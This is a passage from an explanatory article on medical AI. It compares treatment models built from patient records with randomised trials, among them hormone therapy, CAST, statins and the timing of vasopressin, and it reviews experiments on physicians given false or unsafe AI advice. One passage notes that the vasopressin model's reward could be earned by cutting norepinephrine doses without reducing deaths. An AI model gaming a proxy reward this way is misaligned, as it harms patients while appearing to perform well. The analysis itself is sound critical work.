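| Policy | Lowest | Highest with no hidden benefit | Highest possible |
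|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy limited to common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Learned policy, limited to common treatments | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Learned policy, free to use any treatment | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

The best limited policy certainly beats the unrestricted learned policy, because 87.5% is above 83.8%. But without further assumptions, we can't conclude from this model that the limited policy also beats the doctors, whose patients' survival rate in the model could be as high as 89.2%. The records show how many of those patients survived, so this wide range reflects how much of the model is invented, not doubt about the patients' outcomes.

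The best limited policy beats the doctors if rarely used treatments have no hidden benefit. That assumption is questionable, because a doctor may choose an unusual treatment when it suits an unusual patient. Across the learned policies that Alif and colleagues tested, 6.6% of the comparisons involving rarely used treatments had a definite winner without the assumption, and 46.3% had one with it. Assuming instead that these treatments had a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit lowered the share to 24.9%.

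The method does not correct the model's other errors. Alif and colleagues tested it on simulated sepsis patients, whose true treatment effects were known. When they used the true effects of the common treatments, all 152,237 winners it identified were correct. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, 10.6% were wrong. In a further test, they removed diabetes from the description of each patient's state, and the error rate rose from 7.5% to 43.7%. The ventilation and potassium results suggest that real records may leave out equally important facts.

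### When the medical rule is wrong

The rules can be out of date. The risk tables behind the bladder cancer constraints come from patients treated before long courses of BCG, a therapy that stimulates the immune system in the bladder, became common. Abbas and colleagues cite later research on patients who had such courses, which found that tumour stage predicted whether the cancer would progress or kill, while the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predicted whether it would return. The link between higher stage and more recurrence may therefore be weaker than the constraint assumes. The reversed pattern in the trial may be due to treatment, but if part of it was real, the constraint would have removed that part too.

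Strict rules can also rule out useful treatments. A system built to follow Jeter and colleagues' view of vasopressors at normal blood pressure might never have suggested the earlier vasopressor treatment that helped to control shock in a randomised trial.

A treatment policy used at the bedside loses little by leaving out surprising recommendations learned from records, because these need a trial before doctors act on them. Researchers can still study an unrestricted version and test its most promising suggestions. Developers can also forbid only the actions that are almost certainly harmful and penalize those that doctors disagree about.

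Risk models are harder to defend in this way because a wrong constraint affects patients as soon as a hospital uses the model. If people on long-term dialysis do have a lower risk at very high creatinine levels, a curve that can only rise will overstate their risk. A hospital that ranks patients by predicted risk may then give them the last intensive care bed ahead of someone in greater danger.

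## Estimated drug effects compared with randomised trials

In the 1990s, a developer could reasonably have built into a treatment model the false rule that hormone therapy after the menopause lowers the risk of heart disease. Few doctors would have objected, because women rarely have heart attacks before the menopause, oestrogen improves cholesterol levels, and large studies that followed hormone users had found less heart disease among them. In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised that women with heart disease, or at high risk of it, would probably benefit from the therapy.

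Randomised trials provide a check that depends less on what doctors already believe. Researchers choose a question that a trial has answered, estimate the same effect from patient records, and compare the direction, size and uncertainty of the two results. Uncertainty matters because two sound estimates can differ by chance, and a very imprecise estimate is compatible with almost any trial result.

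### Hormone therapy and heart disease

*A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) used data on 70,533 postmenopausal women from the Nurses' Health Study, which has sent questionnaires to American nurses since 1976. It found that current hormone users had major coronary events at 0.61 times the rate of women who had never used hormones, after adjustment for age, smoking and other known risks.

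The Women's Health Initiative then tested the belief in a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The trial was stopped in 2002, about three years early, because the harms outweighed the benefits. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported the final results. Women on hormones developed heart disease at 1.24 times the rate of those on the placebo, with 39 cases per 10,000 women a year compared with 33. In the first year the ratio was 1.81. Chance could just about explain the overall increase, but the results were incompatible with a 39% reduction.

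*Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) found that much of the gap between the observational and trial results came from the design of the analysis. Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, comparing women who had just started oestrogen plus progestin with women who had not, and following both groups from that moment whether or not the starters later stopped. Many people had suspected that the gap arose because hormone users were healthier and wealthier to begin with, which would be the reverse of confounding by indication, where the treated patients are sicker.

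| Comparison | Ratio of heart disease rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, current users and never users | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Trial, hormones and placebo | 1.24 | 1.00 to 1.54 |
| Nurses, starters and non-starters, whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.18 |
| Nurses, starters and non-starters, first two years | 1.42 | 0.92 to 2.20 |

An invented example shows why it matters when a study starts following patients. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 women have a heart attack each year without hormones, and that hormones raise this to 18 in the first year of use and lower it to 9 in each later year. Over five years, 1,000 starters have 54 heart attacks and 1,000 non-starters have 50. A study that enrols women who have already taken hormones for a year misses the first-year increase. Over the next four years, there are 36 heart attacks per 1,000 users and 40 per 1,000 non-users,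 so the hormones look protective.

Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap to length of follow-up and time since the menopause. In their analysis the ratio was 0.84 for women who started hormones within ten years of the menopause and 1.12 for those who started later, although chance could explain that difference. The women in the trial were 63 on average, and most were further past the menopause than the nurses who started hormones. The old belief may therefore have been less wrong for younger women than for the women in the trial.

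### The heart-rhythm drugs in CAST

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave many of them encainide or flecainide, drugs that suppress the extra beats, to try to prevent these deaths. The main comparison in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) included only patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

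Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The extra beats were a sign of danger, so a risk model that predicted higher risk with more of them would have been correct. Doctors wrongly assumed that a drug that suppressed the beats would also remove the danger. A treatment policy rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe the drugs.

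If a model trained on hospital records had shown in 1988 that flecainide raised the death rate, reviewers would probably have called the effect implausible and blamed confounding by indication, since doctors gave the drug to patients with serious heart disease. They might then have deleted the effect from the model. Reviewers can blame confounding by indication whenever a treatment looks harmful in records, and they are often right, but doing so can also lead them to dismiss a real harm.

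Clinicians' ratings would not have caught the mistakes about hormones or flecainide, because most clinicians shared them. Developers who impose a medical rule can at least note whether it is based on trials, observational studies or a biological mechanism. In 1995, the rule about hormones was based on observational studies and a mechanism, so a reviewer who knew this would have had reason to treat it as provisional.

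### A formal test

Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, set out a statistical test of whether an estimate from records conflicts with a trial. Its *null hypothesis*, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that both are estimating the same effect. The test divides the difference between them by the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance:

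T = (estimate from records − estimate from trial) / √(SE_records² + SE_trial²)

If the null hypothesis is true and the samples are large, T lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A value outside that range counts as a conflict.

Researchers compare ratios on a logarithmic scale. For the hormone figures, the original estimate of 0.61 becomes −0.49 and the trial's 1.24 becomes 0.22. The confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.11, so T is about −5.2 and the original estimate clearly fails. The reanalysis estimate of 0.96 gives a T of about −1.7 and passes.

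When the trial reports effects for several groups of patients, Hussain and colleagues compare each one. Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm, so they apply a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With four groups and an overall rate of 5%, the rate for each comparison is 1.25%, and the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.50.

An estimate can pass this test and still be badly biased. Suppose the ratio estimated from the records is 22% too high, a bias of 0.20 on the logarithmic scale, and the standard error of the difference is 0.15, about the same as in the hormone reanalysis. The test would detect this bias only about 27% of the time. Small studies have larger standard errors, so they pass more often than large studies with the same bias.

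The test is meant to help with patients whom no trial has studied. Hussain and colleagues give the example of carfilzomib, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. A 2015 trial measured its effect in patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment, but no trial covered newly diagnosed patients until 2020. One observational dataset contained both groups, and analyses of it reached opposite conclusions about the newly diagnosed patients. The method discards any analysis that conflicts with the trial's results for the patients the trial covered. For patients the trial didn't cover, it reports a range wide enough to include the confidence interval of every remaining analysis. If two analyses remain, with intervals of 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 1.3, the reported range is 0.6 to 1.3.

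This range is reliable only if at least one of the analyses is valid for both kinds of patient, and nobody can check that assumption for the patients without a trial. For example, doctors might choose treatments for newly diagnosed patients for reasons that do not apply to relapsed ones. The test can also reject a sound analysis if the trial's patients differed from those in the records in an unrecorded way that changes how well the drug works.

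### How often records and trials agree

The RCT-DUPLICATE project made such comparisons for 32 trials, which its researchers re-created using data from American health insurers. According to *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials and their non-randomized emulations*, they chose trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria could be measured in insurance claims. They used three databases and combined the results when more than one had suitable data for the same trial.

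*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a broader set of 106 comparisons from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE's. The table also gives figures from RCT-DUPLICATE's main report, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). Correlation measures how closely the estimates from records rise and fall with the trial results, with 1 as a perfect match. The last column gives the share of pairs whose standardised difference, calculated the same way as T, was within 1.96 of zero.

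| Comparisons | Number | Correlation | Difference within 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, closely matched design | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 2026 review, closely matched design | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

Agreement is clearly better when researchers can copy the trial's design closely. In RCT-DUPLICATE, the correlation was 0.93 for the closely matched trials and 0.53 for the 16 that researchers could not match well. But the project defined close matching after the main analysis, so the 0.93 is exploratory. Even in the closely matched groups, fewer than 95% of pairs agree, which is the share expected if the records were unbiased and the estimates differed only by chance. The correlation can also be high despite a consistent error, because it would not change if every estimate from records exaggerated the benefit by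 the same proportion.

Wang, Tang and colleagues summarise a later analysis of 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE trials, which found that three features of the trials explained much of the disagreement. In some trials, treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims do not show individual drugs. In others, patients stopped an existing medicine when they joined, which is unusual in ordinary care. The third feature was a delayed drug effect.

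The 2026 review did not count a comparison as closely matched if treatment started in hospital, and only two of its 106 pairs came from intensive care. Its figure of 87% therefore provides little evidence about whether records can reveal the effects of dialysis, ventilators or vasopressors, which matters for the models in the earlier cases.

Results also vary by field and by definition of agreement. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* lists four measures from RCT-DUPLICATE. The loosest requires only that both estimates point in the same direction. *Estimate agreement* requires the estimate from records to fall inside the trial's confidence interval, and *statistical agreement* requires both estimates and their intervals to lie on the same side of no effect. The fourth is the standardised difference. In cancer research, *Target trial emulation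 in oncology* found that only 9 of 21 re-created trials met both estimate and statistical agreement. Those nine reproduced a median of 80% of the trial's entry criteria, compared with 52% for the rest.

### Statins in British general practice

Treatment thresholds distorted the risk curves for creatinine, but a known threshold can help estimate a drug's effect because it sometimes creates something close to a random assignment. Between 2008 and 2014, British guidelines recommended statins to people whose ten-year cardiovascular risk, calculated with an earlier version of QRISK3, was 20% or more. Someone with a risk of 20% is hardly different from someone with a risk of 19%, but is more likely to get the drug. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* (Scott, Redaniel and colleagues, 2022) used this threshold to estimate the effects of statins in 11,758 patients.

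The method divides the change in the outcome at the threshold by the change in prescribing. Among the practices that followed the guideline most closely, prescribing rose by 18 percentage points at the threshold. If average cholesterol falls by 0.24 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) there, the estimated effect of a prescription is a reduction of 0.24 ÷ 0.18, or about 1.33 mmol/L. This matches the study's estimate, which had a confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.93 mmol/L. Scott and colleagues report that it is similar to the reduction in trials. An ordinary regression on the same patients gave 0.86 mmol/L.

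The team also looked for a jump in hospital admissions for injury or poisoning, which statins should not affect. They found none, which makes it less likely that people just above the threshold differed from those just below it in some other way. However, only about a third of the patients had a later cholesterol reading.

The results for illness are much less informative. The estimated effect on diabetes was an increase of 3.2 percentage points (interval −4.0 to 10.4), while one review of trials had found an increase of about 0.4. Statins appeared to raise the risk of cardiovascular disease by 4.2 points (interval −2.1 to 10.5), the opposite of their effect in trials. If a trial had shown with near certainty that statins lower the risk by 2 points, the standardised difference would be about 1.9, so the estimate would pass the formal test despite having the wrong sign. The study reproduced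 the trials' finding on cholesterol, but its estimates for side effects were too imprecise to confirm or contradict the trials.

### When to start vasopressin

A learned treatment policy can be compared with trials in the same way. Doctors treating septic shock give norepinephrine as the first vasopressor. If the patient needs a high dose, they may add vasopressin, a hormone that tightens the blood vessels through a different mechanism. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to decide when to add it. They trained the model on hourly data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and examined its advice on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

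| In the 10,217 patients | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours after the start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at that time | 9 | 7 |

The model scored better than doctors in off-policy evaluation. When doctors' actions matched the model's recommendations, patients had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

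Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, compared this benefit with the trial literature as part of a critique of the study. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Murray and colleagues conclude that the model's benefit is larger than expected and calls for caution. However, the formal test would not reject a benefit of this size. If 40% of patients die under ordinary care, an odds ratio of 0.81 means about 35% die under the model's advice, a relative risk of 0.88. The standardised difference from the pooled trials is roughly −1.4.

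The pooled trials have mostly tested whether vasopressin works better than norepinephrine, whereas the model recommends when to add one to the other.

The largest of the older trials, the Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST), assigned 778 patients who were already on norepinephrine to receive either low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients in the vasopressin group started the drug an average of 11.9 hours after they qualified for the trial, according to NEJM Clinician, much later than the model's median of four hours after shock began. Among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% died with vasopressin and 35.7% without it, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. This result offers some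 support for earlier treatment.

VANISH, a British trial of 409 patients, started treatment earlier. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives the trial's median norepinephrine dose at the start of vasopressin as about 0.16 µg/kg/min, close to the model's 0.20. Within 28 days, 30.9% of patients assigned to vasopressin had died, compared with 27.5% of those assigned to norepinephrine, a difference that could again be due to chance. But VANISH tested vasopressin as a replacement for norepinephrine and did not compare early with late use of the two together.

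### A trial of earlier vasopressin

In late 2026 a trial addressed a question much closer to the one the model was used to answer. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor other outcomes in a randomised trial published in *JAMA*. The trial included 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). Europa Press' *Sepsis: administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) attributes the trial to the Salt Lake City hospital group Intermountain Health.

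These details match VASSPR, a trial that Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Each hospital alternated month by month between two strategies. In one, nurses added vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and in the other they waited until 0.4. The model's median was 0.20 and the doctors' was 0.37, so the trial compared a wider difference in timing than the one between the model and the doctors. Peltan and colleagues planned to enrol about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%. If the reported trial is VASSPR, it enrolled almost twice as many.

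The trial tested fixed thresholds rather than the model, which considers each patient's blood pressure, organ function and other measurements every hour. Choosing the right patients for earlier treatment could help even if earlier treatment makes no difference on average. But the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, so it was not very selective. Some benefit may also have gone undetected because doctors could depart from the assigned strategy and because some patients may never have reached even the lower threshold, as Peltan and colleagues expected for about three in ten.

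Gaps in the records could have made early vasopressin look better than it is. Murray and colleagues note that the data lacked the timing of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A well-run unit may give both antibiotics and vasopressin early, and the antibiotics may save the lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues added characteristics of the hospitals and units to the analysis and calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away. It was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor associated with both the treatment and death by a ratio of about 1.5 could account for the whole benefit.

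They also checked for an effect of vasopressin on whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered blocks of time, where there should be none. Unrecorded illness or slow antibiotics should not affect this either, so the check could not reveal those problems. The statin team's check on injuries was more useful because some factors that affect heart disease also affect injuries.

Illness severity is another possible explanation. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes evidence that patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses died more often because they were sicker, not because of the exact timing. A low norepinephrine dose when vasopressin begins may therefore be a sign of milder shock. Results from other analyses of records conflict with this explanation. One study in ICU Management & Practice (2025) found 31% lower odds of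 death when vasopressin began within six hours, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients.

The model's reward may have contributed too. Murray and colleagues report that it subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point when the norepinephrine dose fell, so about 20 hours with a falling dose would offset a death. VASST and VANISH confirmed that vasopressin reliably reduces the need for norepinephrine, but neither trial found that it lowered deaths overall. A policy can therefore earn points for using vasopressin without reducing deaths, much as a drug in CAST could suppress extra heartbeats without protecting the patient.

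### Where the comparison falls short

An estimate from records can differ from a trial's result without being wrong. Hormones may affect a woman of 52 differently from a woman of 68, and vasopressin may do more in mild shock than in severe shock. The trial may have used another dose, or many of its patients may have stopped taking the drug. Each of these differences can also cancel out a bias, so that the two results agree even though the estimate from records is biased. Researchers can reduce the problem by applying the trial's entry criteria to the records, but the cancer studies reproduced only 228 of 568 criteria.

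For most questions there is no trial to compare with. Wang, Tang and colleagues excluded 446 studies that had passed their first screening because they imitated a hypothetical trial, and kept 49 that imitated a real one. Learned policies are even harder to compare with trials, because they give different advice for each patient state. No programme of trials could test the AI Clinician's advice for each of its 750 states. At best, a trial can check a broad tendency in the advice, such as starting vasopressin earlier.

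Researchers who already know the trial's answer may also keep adjusting their analysis until it matches. They can change the entry criteria, the follow-up period or the list of adjustments, and each change may be defensible. If a badly biased analysis has a 20% chance of passing the formal test, a team that tries ten independent versions has an 89% chance of at least one pass. The chance would be lower in practice because real versions share the same data, but a published match might still be the best of several attempts. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the 2026 review had publicly registered their protocol. Hernán and colleagues knew the Women's Health Initiative results when they reanalysed the nurses' data. Their design has a strong rationale, but their agreement with the trial is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

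Researchers can avoid this by fixing the analysis before the trial results are available. The semaglutide study used measures of agreement chosen in advance and compared its estimate with one of its two trials, SURPASS-CVOT, once the results became available. Kalimouttou and colleagues published their vasopressin model more than a year before the 2026 trial, so they could not have fitted it to the result.

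### Trials of the tools themselves

A tool built on a correct estimate of a drug's effect may still not help patients, because doctors may ignore its advice, receive it too late or follow it in the wrong cases. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, therefore recommends testing a policy in stages, first on data from other hospitals, then in "silent" use, where nobody sees its recommendations, then as limited decision support, and finally in a controlled study of patients' outcomes. The vasopressin model has been through only the first stage. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

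Trials of this kind are rare even for tools already on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Leo Anthony Celi, one of the AI Clinician's developers, co-wrote the paper.

| | Devices | Share of all |
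|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication from the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute rather than outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. This route does not require evidence that either device improves health. The earlier study *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of a randomised trial for only 6 of 691 devices.

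The true number of tested devices may be higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and used an automated search for publications, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance or used a different product name. The devices are also a different mix of tools from the models in the earlier cases. Radiology accounts for 78% of them, and software that finds a fracture in an image does not have to estimate a treatment's effect. Only three of the 34 registered trials concerned treatment guidance.

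## Physicians who receive wrong treatment advice

Few tools have been tested in a trial that measured patients' outcomes, so many rely on the treating physician to notice bad advice. American regulators also rely on the physician. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, note that under the European Union's AI Act, people are also expected to validate or reject AI output in healthcare. Their study tested whether physicians would do so when the evidence contradicted the AI.

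### Sixty patients with false labels

Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians online for two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. According to the instructions, an AI system had classified each patient as highly or less sensitive to a new, unproven drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

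The labels were false, because the drug had the same effect in both groups of 30. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct answer.

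| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, treatment differed between the two labels by about 0.9 standard deviations and ratings by about 0.7, which are substantial effects. The physicians had more than ten years' experience on average. In the first experiment, neither their stated attitudes to AI nor their stated trust in this system predicted how closely they followed the labels.

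With the effective drug, the average physician left 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Treating them would have produced about seven more recoveries.

### Why the labels seemed right

When physicians followed the labels, the labels looked correct. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who compared these totals would have made the same error as a model that mistakes the effects of care for traits of the patients. The right comparison was between treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often.

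That does not explain the second experiment, where the totals were also equal. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, yet rated the drug as fairly effective. Vinas and colleagues suggest that when people often give a treatment and often see recoveries, they come to believe that the treatment causes the recoveries. Physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated the drug as more effective for those patients.

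No group received the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments don't show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from AI. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made similar mistakes with labels that the researchers had not attributed to AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that physicians in a randomised study adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or a human specialist.

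The physicians also knew nothing about the disease and had no other information about the patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the system may therefore have been sensible, and they warn against applying the results directly to real care.

### Safe and unsafe doses for sepsis

A group at Imperial College London that includes developers of the AI Clinician ran experiments on sepsis, a disease the physicians knew well. In the first, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients described on a computer. They saw no advice for some patients, and for others they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the measurements that had most influenced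 it.

When doctors saw the AI's dose, their fluid prescriptions shifted by an average of 90 mL an hour. The shift was about the same, at 85 mL, when they also saw an explanation. When they saw other doctors' doses instead, it was 70 mL, which could have been due to chance. The experiment had no agreed right answers, so it measured how much advice influences doctors but not how often they catch errors.

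Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured how physicians respond to unsafe recommendations. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis. They chose doses, saw what they believed was an AI recommendation, and could then revise their choice. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. One unsafe recommendation greatly increased the vasopressor for a patient with raised blood pressure and leaking heart valves.

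The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the dose. Physicians had asked for such help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, so a request does not always mean that the physician had noticed an error.

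Unsafe advice can also influence physicians who reject it. Festor and colleagues measured its pull on each prescription:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

Suppose a physician plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.60, and settles on 0.15. The influence is only 0.1, because the physician moved a tenth of the way toward the recommendation, but the dose has risen by half. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

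The conditions made errors easier to catch than they would be on a busy ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have led physicians to stop more of them. The physicians had no time pressure, committed to a dose of their own first, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. The nurse tried to persuade each physician to accept one of the two unsafe recommendations. Two of the 38, both junior, changed their minds and let the unsafe dose go ahead.

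### Explanations and wrong advice

The simulated AI gave four kinds of explanation with each dose, including the dose's predicted effect on mortality and the past cases that had most influenced the recommendation. In theory, a physician who sees a strange dose can find the fault by reading the explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, using data from 19 of the physicians, who wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

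The physicians' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. Physicians looked at the explanations slightly more in unsafe cases, but the sample was too small to show whether the difference was real. Festor and colleagues also report that physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice.

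Each patient's explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so physicians could not have used them to tell the two apart. The study was therefore not a fair test of good explanations, but it does show that physicians can reject bad advice without relying much on explanations. Physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they had looked at them.

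Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 paper cites two experiments. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In the other, explanations did not stop clinicians from following poor advice about psychiatric drugs. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when wrong AI advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students given the same task followed wrong advice more often.

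These results may differ because of what the physicians already knew. An intensive care doctor has a good idea of a normal vasopressor dose, and an experienced family doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with many past cases. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study had only the labels and the recoveries they saw to judge by.

### Clinicians who follow part of the advice

Treatment advice often has several parts, and clinicians can accept some and reject others. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients from real records. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from a retrained version of the AI Clinician. The researchers chose moments when this advice differed from what doctors usually did.

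Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the vasopressor but adding fluid, or by agreeing with a treatment but delaying it. Three either accepted a recommendation completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were of their own view. Two followed at least part of every recommendation.

Clinicians chose the same overall treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they did not. Showing them which measurements had influenced the advice made them more confident in the AI but no more likely to agree with it. Nobody knows the best treatment for these patients, so the study could not measure how much bad advice the clinicians caught. Accepting only part of a recommendation could remove a dangerous part, but it could also separate two treatments that work only together.

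### Errors visible in one patient and errors visible only in groups

A physician can recognise a grossly wrong dose from a single patient, because it falls far outside the usual range or conflicts with an obvious sign such as high blood pressure. A small error that always goes in the same direction is much harder to see. Before seeing any advice, the physicians in the eye-tracking study chose fluid doses that differed from the group average by a mean of 217 mL an hour. If a system always recommended 50 mL an hour too much, each recommendation would look like an ordinary difference of opinion, but every patient who received the recommended dose for a day would get an extra 1.2 litres.

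Physicians would not quickly notice the error from patients' outcomes either, since knowing the doses barely helped Park and colleagues predict how sepsis patients would fare over the following hours. A physician who gives slightly too much fluid is unlikely to see a clear effect in any one patient.

The asthma effect is similar. In the pneumonia data, it would lower an 86-year-old's predicted risk from about 15% to 12%. If the true risk is 15%, a physician would need to follow about 1,000 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 50 years at 20 patients a year. If the predictions are low because of intensive care, the physician would not detect the error even after 1,000 patients, as long as those patients kept receiving that care.

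Medical knowledge could reveal the error sooner. If the screen showed that asthma had *lowered* this patient's score, a physician could object without waiting for any outcomes. Some doctors in the 2023 Imperial experiment said that the measurements in the explanations seemed medically implausible. But a physician who sees only a risk of 12% has no such reason to object. People who review the whole model before a hospital uses it are in a better position to catch errors like this.

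People may find a consistent error harder to notice when a system is usually right. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a simulated AI classified 50 of 60 tissue samples correctly but was always wrong about the ten with one mix of cells. People who worked with it adopted its bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a later experiment with 175 students, in which a warning reduced this effect. Neither experiment tested physicians, who might bring more knowledge to the task but also have many other things to attend to.

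### Rejecting good advice

A treatment policy that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend treatment that doctors would not have chosen. Its advice might be better on average but occasionally harmful, and a physician who sees an unusual dose may not be able to tell whether it would help or harm the patient. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

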